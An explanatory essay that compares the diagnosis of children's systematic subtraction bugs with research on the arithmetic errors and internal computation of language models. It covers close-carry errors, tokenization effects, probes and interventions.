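A pupil can work out 403 − 128 = 275 by borrowing or by equal additions. A pupil who borrows changes the 4 to 3, the 0 to 9 and the 3 to 13, then works out 13 − 8, 9 − 2 and 3 − 1. A pupil who uses equal additions changes the top 3 to 13 and the 2 below the zero to 3, which gives 13 − 8 = 5. The next column is now 0 − 3, so the pupil changes the 0 to 10 and the bottom 1 to 2, and works out 10 − 3 = 7 and 4 − 2 = 2. Both pupils write 275, so the answer doesn't show which method either used.

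Their mistakes would be more informative. Borrowing has a special step for a zero, and a fault in that step causes errors only when the pupil has to borrow from a zero. Equal additions treats a zero like any other top digit that may be too small, so a pupil who never adds one to the next bottom digit will go wrong with or without a zero.

| Procedure | 453 − 128 | 403 − 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Either method, done correctly | 325 | 275 |
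| Borrow-From-Zero | 325 | 375 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | 325 | 185 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement | 335 | 385 |
| Equal additions, never adding one to the bottom digit | 335 | 385 |

A pupil who writes 325 and 375, and repeats the pattern on similar problems, has probably learned to borrow. The repetition matters because a pupil using equal additions could also write 375 by forgetting once to change the bottom 1 to 2.

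The last two rows of the table show the limit of this reasoning. In both cases, the pupil adds ten to any top digit that is too small and changes nothing else. The two procedures give the same answer to every subtraction problem, so no written test can show which method the pupil has half learned. A teacher would still want to know, because one pupil needs to learn to take one from the next top digit and the other needs to learn to add one to the next bottom digit.

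### Matching the answers and matching the algorithm

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this the difference between weak and strong equivalence. According to the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

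Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It might be calculating

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*,

or it might do the same multiplication and then add 2*n* − *n* instead of *n*. Both programs return 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8, and they will never disagree. Flanagan was willing to accept either as an explanation of what the computer does. Buller objected that they make incompatible claims about the states the computer passes through, so at most one can be true. He also pointed out that if one algorithm can produce a set of outputs, indefinitely many others can too.

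Pylyshyn counted errors as evidence for strong equivalence, because they are unintended effects of the way a system works. Errors therefore help to distinguish borrowing from equal additions. They help less in choosing between descriptions of the same bug, because each description has to produce the same wrong digits. For example, Langley and Ohlsson's program built a version of Borrow-From-Zero that has an extra step but gives the same answers as Brown and Burton's. Similarly, the bug Doesn't-Borrow can come from either of two missing rules.

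Buller argued that choosing the simplest program that fits assumes, without evidence, that the brain uses only efficient procedures. He cited a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. People took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position made no difference, as if they went through the whole list even after finding it. Buller took this as a sign of inefficiency, but Sternberg proposed a model in which checking the whole list is more efficient than stopping early. Which procedure is more efficient therefore depends on the system's basic operations, and these are part of what the investigator is trying to discover. Brown and VanLehn had a related problem with subtraction, since they could often divide the same skill into steps in more than one way.

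### Anderson's argument about representation

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, extended the problem to how people represent information in their minds. Psychologists were debating whether mental images are like pictures or sets of abstract statements, called propositions. Anderson argued that a claim about representation can't be tested without a claim about the processes that use the representation, and that different processes can make up for a difference in representation.

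His proof begins with a model that turns a stimulus into an internal representation, changes it by a process *T*, and produces a response by a process *D*. Suppose that a function *f* translates each of these representations into a different representation of another kind, and that a computer could carry out the translation in both directions. A second model can then use the new representations with the processes

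*T*\* = *f T f*⁻¹ and *D*\* = *D f*⁻¹,

where the operation on the right comes first. *T*\* translates a representation back into the original kind, applies *T*, and translates the result into the new kind. *D*\* translates back and then applies *D*. Every state of the first model has a counterpart in the second, so the two models always respond alike. They can also take the same time, provided that the second model does its extra translating fast enough.

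The second model doesn't have to translate back and forth. In Anderson's main example, people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. One model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. The other stores a list of lines and angles and changes the recorded angle in equally small steps.

The argument also applies to subtraction. One pupil might think of 52 as two written digits and another as beads on two rods. To borrow, the first changes the 5 to a 4 and the second removes a bead from the tens rod, and either pupil can forget that step. Every bug in written digits has a counterpart in beads, so even the wrong answers don't show how the pupil represents the numbers.

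Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusion. He denied that a reversible translation always connects the states of rival theories. He also denied that a propositional model deserves as much belief as an image model just because it can account for the same data. Anderson had considered a similar objection, that one theory predicts a result while the other is only adjusted to fit it afterwards. He answered that a successful prediction supports a representation and its processes together, not the representation alone.

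Hayes-Roth's objection is reasonable when someone has built the rival model just to copy the first, but it is weaker when both explanations are plausible from the start, as with the two half-learned methods of subtraction.

Anderson hoped that parsimony and efficiency might at least show how many kinds of representation people have, but he found that parsimony favoured one kind and efficiency favoured three. Physiological evidence could settle the matter in principle, though he thought it unlikely to. This obstacle is smaller with language models, because investigators can record their internal activity.

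He did not conclude that testing models is pointless. A model with many equivalents can still be wrong, and evidence against it counts equally against all of them. For instance, correct answers that rule out Always-Borrow-Left also rule out any other procedure that gives the same answers as that bug. A successful diagnosis therefore identifies a family of procedures, any of which would predict the pupil's next answer. VanLehn made a similarly modest claim, that bugs are "only a notation for systematic errors and not an explanation". He warned against taking the comparison with computer programs too literally, because pupils' bugs are unstable.

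### Scratch marks, solution times and speech

To narrow the family further, an investigator needs evidence of the steps between the problem and the answer, and a pupil's written marks can supply some of it. In 403 − 128, a pupil who borrows usually crosses out the 4 and the 0, while a pupil using equal additions changes the bottom digits, so the marks can show which method each used even if both write 275. The marks may not show this if both write 385, since each has added tens to the top digits and changed nothing else.

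Solution times can also help identify the procedure. A pupil who borrows has to deal with every zero next to the ones column before writing the first digit of the answer, while a pupil who uses equal additions does not. If extra zeros delay the first digit, the pupil is probably borrowing. Pylyshyn called this relative complexity evidence, based on the idea that a correct model should need more processing for problems that people find harder.

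Anderson's proof limits what we can infer from response times, because a rival model may be able to reproduce them. Buller argued that response times can be evidence for one algorithm over another only if each kind of state in the algorithm corresponds to a particular kind of brain state. He concluded that mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain.

An investigator can also ask pupils to think aloud, as Sleeman did in his algebra interviews. But people seldom mention every goal they are pursuing, and some children say almost nothing.

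### The order in which pupils write the digits

VanLehn, Ball and Kowalski (1989), in *Non-LIFO Execution of Cognitive Procedures*, recorded the order of pupils' pen strokes. They hoped to see pupils get stuck and improvise, as repair theory predicts. From three classrooms, they chose 33 third-graders who had rare bugs or whose errors no set of bugs could explain. Each child worked alone, writing with a special pen on a test page that lay on an electronic tablet. The test had about 13 problems, chosen to bring out the errors that child had made before. Data from seven children were lost because of faulty equipment, leaving 26 children.

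VanLehn and colleagues couldn't tell from the recordings when the children were stuck. The children paused for long periods, but mostly to count out a number fact such as 15 − 7, and they spoke too little for their comments to be worth analysing. The order in which they wrote things down was more informative, and the researchers compared it with the correct and faulty procedures they already had from earlier tests.

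| Evidence | Children whose work fitted a known procedure |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 25 of 26 |
| Answers and order of writing | 15 of 26 |

Three of the remaining 11 children made no scratch marks, so nobody could tell how they borrowed. The other eight wrote their marks and digits in an order that the procedures didn't predict. In 83 − 44, Hilda crossed out the 8, added ten to the 3, and only then wrote the reduced digit above the 8. Janine sometimes did all the borrowing for a problem before writing any of the answer. In 702 − 108, she instead finished each column before starting the next. She changed the 2 to 12 and wrote 4, changed the 0 to 9 and wrote 9, then reduced the 7 and wrote 5. Paul used the standard order for nine problems, another order for one, and Janine's borrowing-first order for the last three.

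Eight of the 26 children worked in unusual orders, but only one of them, Angela, sometimes got wrong answers because of it. For the other seven, the known procedures had the right steps in the wrong sequence. Unusual orders are probably less common among pupils in general, because VanLehn and colleagues deliberately chose children with odd errors.

To explain the results, they gave each simulated pupil a set of preferences about which unfinished step to do next. The standard method needed nine preferences. Five of these, such as starting with the ones column, are necessary for correct answers, and the other four are only conventions. Changing a few preferences reproduced nearly everything unusual about the order in which the eight children wrote.

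This explanation conflicts with an assumption in many models of thinking, including VanLehn's own Sierra, that people always work on the goal they formed most recently. Programmers call this rule last in, first out, or LIFO. Under it, a pupil who has begun a column must finish it before starting another. Janine broke the rule by doing all the borrowing first and the subtractions afterward.

But a model that follows the rule can fit most of the same data if a child has learned several complete procedures and switches between them. VanLehn and colleagues looked for evidence against this alternative. They reasoned that switching in the middle of a problem would be hard, because one procedure leaves the page in a state that another isn't designed to continue from. Janine clearly mixed methods within each of two problems. They thought this only slightly supported their own explanation, so even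 a record of every pen stroke could not rule out either account of the child's procedure.

### Adding badly or following another rule

Even an investigator who knew every step a pupil takes would still have to explain why those steps count as a mistake. *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025), an essay on a personal website, describes an imaginary adult called Johnson who always forgets to carry, and so answers 115 to 68 + 57. He correctly answers general questions about addition, such as whether (*a* + *b*) + *c* always equals *a* + (*b* + *c*). According to the essay, Johnson means addition by the plus sign but does it badly. Yet his sums would look the same if he used the sign to mean a different operation, addition without carrying, and did it perfectly.

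The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a general form of this problem in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein*. Kripke imagines a sceptic talking to someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, the right answer to 68 + 57 is 5, and nothing in the person's past answers contradicts this. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus. That fact must also show why they *ought* to answer 125, not only that they would.

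Someone who only sometimes forgets to carry can still mean addition. Johnson is a harder case because he never carries. If what he means depends only on what he would answer, then he means addition without carrying, and he has no bug. Kripke objected to theories that define meaning this way because people can be disposed to make mistakes.

*Meaning, mistake and miscalculation* defends such theories, partly by arguing that nobody could be disposed to make systematic mistakes with many ordinary words. Arithmetic seems different because people can check a written sum in other ways, such as by counting.

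In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman offers a defence that suits arithmetic better. He argues that what a person means depends on everything they say and are disposed to say, taken together. A disposition is a mistake if it conflicts with others that are more firmly entrenched. For example, someone who calls a raccoon a cat in poor light is wrong because they would call it a raccoon in better light.

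By this standard, Johnson is probably adding badly. He says that addition is associative, but addition without carrying is not. It gives (5 + 5) + 10 = 20, but 5 + (5 + 10) becomes 5 + 15, for which Johnson would write 10. If he also combined piles of 68 and 57 objects and counted 125, that would be further evidence that his answer of 115 is a mistake by his own standards.

In a solution he attributed to Wittgenstein, Kripke gave up the search for a fact about the individual. Instead, a community can say that someone means addition if that person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. A pupil with Borrow-From-Zero agrees with the class on most subtractions and would easily count as meaning subtraction. A pupil with Smaller-From-Larger disagrees on nearly every problem that requires borrowing, so it is less clear whether that pupil agrees often enough.

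Bug analysis describes a pupil's work as a departure from the correct procedure, so it assumes that the pupil is trying to subtract. This assumption does not affect predictions, because a pupil correctly carrying out a different operation could write the same digits. But without it, an investigator could not call the answers errors or say that the pupil holds a mistaken belief.

The assumption is usually safe in a classroom, and a teacher can partly check it. The teacher could ask a pupil who wrote 375 for 403 − 128 to add 128 to 375, which gives 503. If the pupil then agrees that something must be wrong, the answer is wrong by the pupil's own standard as well as the teacher's. Some pupils may not react this way. VanLehn and colleagues cited work by Resnick and Omanson on pupils who could state the principles of subtraction but didn't seem to care when their own solutions violated those principles.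 It is hard to say whether these pupils hold the principle or the faulty procedure more firmly.

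## Diagnosing language models from their arithmetic errors

When someone asks a language model only for the answer to a sum, the model leaves no crossings-out or pen strokes to examine. It reads and writes text in *tokens*, units that may hold one digit or several, and it writes its answer one token at a time from left to right, whereas the school method works from right to left because each column needs the carry from the column on its right. In 147 + 255 = 402, a carry starts in the ones column (7 + 5 = 12), passes through the tens (4 + 5 + 1 = 10) and turns the 3 in the hundreds into a 4. The model has to allow for both carries before it writes the first digit, because it can't go back and change that digit.

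### What changes in the method

An investigator can tell a slip from a bug much more easily in a language model than in a child, because they can give the model the same sum hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the earlier ones. A child who retakes a test may remember the problems or have learned something in between.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a large set of additions and multiplications. Models with similar accuracy at the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. For example, suppose two models each get half of a set of sums right at the first attempt. If one has an even chance on every sum, it will almost certainly solve all of them at least once in 32 attempts, but if the other always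 solves the same half and never the rest, it will still have solved only half.

Giving a model the same problem repeatedly is informative only if its answers can vary. A model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software can either draw one at random according to these probabilities or always take the most probable. If it always takes the most probable, the model will normally repeat the same wrong answer even when the right one was almost as probable, so a near tie looks like a stable bug.

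The investigator also has to decide which process to test. A model with a calculator tool may not add at all, and a model that writes out its working may get different results from one that has to answer at once. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) gave three versions of Olmo-3-7B, from successive stages of training, the same sums with and without written working. Only the final version did significantly better with written working, by 6.2 percentage points. Dalton then had each version finish from working that another had written. The final version's working led to more correct answers whichever version used it, which suggests that some of the computation happens in the written steps. A bug found in immediate answers may therefore not appear when the model writes out its steps.

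The wording of a problem can change the task a model attempts. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced digits and signs with words and gave the models a dictionary to translate them. In one case, 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 consistently recognised the sum, but the reasoning model o1 sometimes answered the question instead. "Paris" is a wrong answer, but it isn't evidence of how o1 adds. As with a pupil, an investigator has to check that the model is attempting the intended problem.

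### Ten thousand sums for each model

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues, all at Google, looked for patterns in the errors of leading models from 2024 and 2025. They used the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They drew 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, making 10,000 sums. If a reply contained several numbers, they marked it correct if any of them was right.

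Most of the models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell much further as the numbers got longer. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and its few errors came from not running a program or from miscopying the result.

Bie and colleagues then checked the wrong answers for two faults. The first is misalignment, in which one number is a few places out of line with the other, as when a pupil lines numbers up on the left. For example, the correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. Moving the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that begins 567900 counts as misaligned. They tried shifts of up to ten places in either direction and counted a match only if the first six digits were the same. At most 20 of the roughly one million possible six-digit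 beginnings would match, so a random answer would pass about 0.002% of the time.

The second fault occurs at a *close carry*, a column that adds up to exactly 9 or 10, including any carry into it. The test finds the first wrong digit from the left. If that digit is one too large and the next column to the right adds up to 9, the model has carried when it shouldn't have. If the digit is one too small and the next column adds up to 10, the model has failed to carry. In 11 + 19 = 30, the ones column adds up to 10, so any answer from 20 to 29 counts as a close-carry error.

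| Model | Digits per token | Errors that fit either fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long.

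These percentages are high, but neither test requires the whole answer to match, so the standard is looser than the one Brown and VanLehn set for children. The close-carry test ignores everything after the first wrong digit. Chance still can't explain the results. About 19% of columns in random sums are close carries, and only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits each kind, so about 2% of errors would pass if the first wrong digit were random.

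### How tokens affect the errors

GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers had a length divisible by three. Bie and colleagues traced this to how it splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78, and the last group is complete only when the number's length is a multiple of three.

The rate of misalignment showed the same three-digit cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all appear to group digits this way. It showed no such cycle in the Gemini and Gemma models, which use a separate token for each digit. The size of the shift also fits this explanation. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned two numbers, the shift was most often three places, the length of a full token. In the Gemini and Gemma models, it was most often one place.

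The six models differ in many ways besides their tokens, so a better test changes only the tokens. According to Bie and colleagues, Singh and Strouse did this in 2024 by adding separators to numbers so that GPT-4 would group the digits from the right, and its accuracy improved. But three-digit tokens aren't necessarily worse overall, because the models with one-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors. Longer tokens may prevent some of these errors even though incomplete groups cause others.

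This affects the choice of test problems. For GPT-5, a 13-digit sum has an incomplete token in each number and a 12-digit sum has none, though the two look much the same on paper. An investigator who used only lengths of 6, 9 and 12 digits would miss the effect.

### Errors that are random in when they occur and systematic in where

Bie and colleagues proposed a simple model of close-carry errors. The language model gets every other column right, and at each close carry it fails with probability *p*, regardless of what happened at the others. If a sum has *n* close carries, the probability of a correct answer is

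(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For example, if a model fails at 5% of close carries, its chance of correctly answering a sum with 15 of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. A sum with 15 close carries typically has about 75 digits.

This formula alone would be weak evidence, because *p* can be chosen to fit any accuracy. But the model also predicts where the first error will fall. The probability of getting exactly *i* close carries right before the first error is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. To test this, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries, set *p* for each language model from its overall error rate, and counted the close carries it got right before the first error. The predictions were often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several language models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than predicted.

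Such errors occur unpredictably but mostly in one kind of column, so they don't fit the usual distinction between slips and bugs. A pupil with a bug in the carrying step would go wrong at every close carry, not at one in 20. A pupil who makes ordinary slips might forget a carry in any column, including one that adds up to 17. A program like DEBUGGY would probably diagnose the model as using the correct method with random slips. That diagnosis would not show that the errors are concentrated in about a fifth of the columns. To represent this, the program would need a separate error rate for each kind of column.

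"Random" may also be too strong a word. Bie and colleagues tested different sums rather than repeating one many times. Their results show that failures at different close carries are roughly independent, but the other digits in the sum could determine which carries fail. Asking for one 75-digit sum several hundred times, with answers free to vary, would help settle this. The first error should move from one close carry to another if the failures are random, but keep returning to the same place if the digits determine them.

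### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that these columns are difficult because a model writing a digit takes account of only one column further to the right. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they carry into the hundreds and the answer begins with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, and whether they produce a carry depends on the ones digits, which the model does not use when writing the hundreds digit. It therefore has to guess between 3 and 4.

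They tested this on three small models released in 2023 and 2024. For Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, they wrote five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The first digit of the answer was often wrong in only two sets, those in which the tens digits add up to 9. One set had a carry from the ones, as in 246 + 155 = 401, and the other didn't, as in 256 + 142 = 398. The models had little trouble when the tens digits themselves produced the carry, as in 252 + 163 = 415, so they could carry in general.

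Baeumel and colleagues also calculated how often a model using this shortcut should get the first digit right. Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and the model has to guess at only one of them, which gives

(18 + 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%.

Gemma-7B scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral-7B scored 94.6% and 97.5%. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 19 totals are not equally common. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add to 9, so with random digits the shortcut should be right only about 95% of the time. Gemma-7B did better than that, which suggests that it used the ones column to some extent. The five sets of sums are better evidence because they show where the errors occur.

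If the models use this shortcut, they should also find it harder to add more numbers, because the carry can then take more values. With four numbers, it can be as high as 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. Accuracy fell roughly as Baeumel and colleagues predicted, though the models did worse than predicted with eight or more numbers.

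Llama-3-8B, the third model, also seemed to look ahead by one digit rather than one token, although it writes three digits per token. Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums such as 111382 + 111634 = 223016, where a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds (3 + 6 = 9) and into the thousands. Llama-3-8B often got the thousands digit wrong in these sums, but not when the hundreds digits produced the carry themselves. Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models.

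### An estimate that falls on the wrong side of a whole number

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed instead that the model uses all the columns to the right, but only approximately. They expressed the carry as a decimal called the carry potential. For the hundreds digit in 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9 and contribute 0.9, and the ones digits add up to 12 and contribute 0.12. The total is 1.02, which rounds down to the correct carry, 1. If the model's estimate is slightly too low, such as 0.99, it rounds down to 0 and the answer begins with 3 instead of 4.

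Errors should therefore be most common when the carry potential is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found this pattern when they gave Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They got the best fit by assuming that the errors in the estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

The two explanations make the same prediction for many sums, including 147 + 255, but they can be told apart, as two bugs can, by sums for which their predictions differ. The table shows how often each explanation predicts a wrong first digit, using Wen and colleagues' figure of 0.05. That figure comes from much longer sums, so the percentages in the last column are only illustrative.

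| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Carry potential | Wrong if the model looks one column ahead | Wrong if the model rounds an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 361 + 130 = 491 | 9 | 0.91 | 50% | 4% |
| 261 + 140 = 401 | 10 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | 1.15 | 0% | 0.1% |

The second and third sums can distinguish between the explanations. Bie and colleagues' close-carry test can't, because it counts all of the first three sums as close carries. Baeumel and colleagues' sets as a whole can't either, because the set with a carry from the tens can include both totals of 10 and totals where errors are much less likely. A test built from sums like the second and third would be easy to run on any model.

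### Do models follow the rules of addition?

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 models, mostly from 2024, had learned the rules of addition, rather than looking for a faulty procedure. They checked three properties that they expected of any model that had learned the rules. The order of the two numbers shouldn't matter, nor should replacing the digits with other symbols, and accuracy shouldn't rise as the numbers get longer. They concluded that the models failed all three tests and were matching familiar patterns.

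For the first test, they gave models 50,000 pairs of numbers in both orders, with ten attempts at each. The table shows how many pairs a model got right in one order and wrong in the other when its answers could vary between attempts.

| Model | In at least five of ten attempts | In all ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1,678 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,232 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,961 | 151 |
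| Qwen2.5-72B | 812 | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,086 | 1,771 |

Yan and colleagues' headline figure is higher, with violations in up to 20% of pairs. It comes from small models that always gave their most probable answer, a setting that can make near ties between answers look like bugs. In the table, nearly all of the two 8B models' violations disappear under the stricter standard, so the order of the numbers seldom made a consistent difference for them. But Llama-3.3-70B had 1,771 pairs that it always got right in one order and always wrong in the other, which random slips are very unlikely to produce.

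But a model can fail this test and still be following a procedure. A pupil who misreads digits only in the bottom number, for example, would get different answers when the numbers change places. A faulty procedure can also pass, since someone who never carries gets 115 for both 68 + 57 and 57 + 68.

The length test has a similar weakness. Yan and colleagues reported that accuracy often fell for numbers of 4 to 6 digits and recovered for 8 to 10, which they took as a sign that models use separate tricks for different lengths. Bie and colleagues' results suggest tokenization as another cause, since it alone can make some longer sums easier than shorter ones. The recovery is also slight in some models. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 99% at three digits to 79% at nine and stayed there up to 13 digits.

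The most dramatic results came from the third test, in which Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy dropped from 99.8% to 7.5%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 98.9% to 16.1%. These models could not transfer their skill to the new notation. But the test also requires translating the symbols, which most adults would find hard without pencil and paper. Models trained to reason at length lost much less accuracy. On a measure of adding the digits in each column, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 74% to 1%, while a version of Llama-70B trained on the output of a reasoning model fell from 69% to 43%. Part of the drop may therefore come from a lack of working space rather than a failure to learn the rule.

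Yan and colleagues also tried stating the rules of addition in the prompt, with examples, but this made the models perform worse. Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying fell by about 29 percentage points. If the model could follow the rules on request, stating them would presumably have helped, so the way it adds seems to have little connection with its ability to read a description of the method.

### A faulty algorithm or no algorithm

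Researchers disagree about how to describe these results. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts a step-by-step algorithm like the one people use with a more complicated way of extracting patterns. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that Gemma-2-2b, a small model, had not learned a general rule for addition. Bie and colleagues described larger models' errors as failures in the steps of long addition, but also wrote that the models rely on error-prone strategies.

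The errors are evidence against the idea that the models use the school method with a small fault. In that method, carrying from a column that adds up to 10 is no harder than carrying from one that adds up to 17, so a model using it should miss both carries about equally often. Bie and colleagues found that errors at close carries were much more common than other carrying errors, which fits a model that works from the left and has to predict the carry.

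Errors in multiplication are even less like a pupil's. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models. When Qwen3.5-2B wrote the wrong tens digit, that digit had the same parity as the correct one (both odd or both even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. If the digit should have been 9, for example, the model usually wrote 1, 3, 5 or 7. Forgetting a carry in long multiplication would not produce this pattern, because the carry can be odd or even. Bolton and colleagues also found that Wen and colleagues' account of rounding errors did not fit the multiplications. They suggested that the model represents a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, but they have not yet tested this.

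The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which was more accurate overall, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. A bug library built for one model therefore may not work for another, even one from the same developer.

Other tasks have produced similar partly correct answers. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemma 4 26B's most common error when counting items was a total exactly ten too low. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* that models often left the minus sign off an otherwise correct answer.

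Models that make these errors can still be following a procedure. Random 75-digit numbers are almost certainly absent from a model's training text, so a model that gets most columns right when adding them must be doing something that works for numbers it has never seen. Looking one column ahead and guessing when that column's digits add up to 9 is also a procedure, since it gives an answer to every sum. To be a rival explanation, "pattern matching" must specify which patterns the model uses and what wrong digits they would produce; without those details, it is as vague as the BUGGY player's diagnosis of "random errors in carryover".

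A model might also combine several shortcuts, and then no single bug would fit its errors. Dalton noted in November 2026 that nobody had yet shown that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm.

The results also go out of date quickly. The detailed error studies from October and November 2026 used small open models, and the leading models that Bie and colleagues tested are from 2024 and 2025. In an August survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) still listed adding large integers among the elementary tasks that frontier models get wrong. But the 87.9% figure, for instance, applies only to Claude Opus 4.1 answering without written working or a calculator. Its successors may make errors in different columns, or make none until the numbers are much longer.

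## Checking the diagnosis against a language model's internal computation

An investigator can collect a child's answers, crossings-out and even pen strokes, but never sees the procedure that produced them. A language model is a very long calculation, and anyone with a copy of it can rerun the calculation and record every number along the way. Many developers publish copies of their models, known as open models. If a model's errors suggest that it looks only one column ahead when it adds, an investigator can search inside it for a computation that does this.

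### Reading and altering internal activity

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and each layer adds an adjustment to these numbers using attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, for example from the two numbers in a sum to the equals sign. Each layer also has thousands of neurons, and each neuron responds to some pattern in the list by adjusting the list. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

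A *probe* shows what information the activations contain. To look for the carry, an investigator records the activations for several hundred sums, labels each sum with its correct carry, and trains the probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new sums, the activations contain the carry in a readable form, but the model may not use it. The activations at the equals sign contain information about both numbers, so the probe might compute the carry from them even if the model never does.

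An *intervention* tests whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The investigator runs the model on one problem and saves the output of one component, then runs the model on a second problem and replaces that component's output with the saved one. If the component does what the investigator thinks, the answer to the second problem should change predictably. This is like secretly changing one digit in a pupil's working and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

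### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used interventions to find the parts of four open models that do arithmetic. In their main example, Llama-3-8B had to complete "226 − 68 =". They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far each swap moved the model from answering 158 towards answering 38. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the equals sign, and neurons in the second half of the layers produced the answer. When they replaced the output of all the remaining components with an average value, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

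About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of each one for many pairs of numbers. One neuron became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to simple properties, such as whether a number was even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, so it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to a type of rule, although they had defined the types after looking at the plots.

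They then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. On problems to which that type's rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It usually fell less on other problems. The model still got most of the problems right because other rules still supported the correct answer.

This is very different from a procedural network, in which one altered step produces the same wrong digits every time. If a model loses one of many partial rules, the correct answer gets less support. If the model then answers wrongly, its answer depends on all the other rules. A wrong answer also doesn't mean that a rule is missing. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more of the heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

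### Numbers as positions on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how models represent the numbers they add. They gave three open models all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

They found that each model places a number on a line and on several circles at once, a shape they called a generalised helix. The circles have 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. On the ten-step circle, 6, 16 and 36 share one position, like hours on a clock face. On the hundred-step circle, every number from 0 to 99 has its own position. In mathematical terms, nine quantities describe a number *a*: *a* itself, and

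cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

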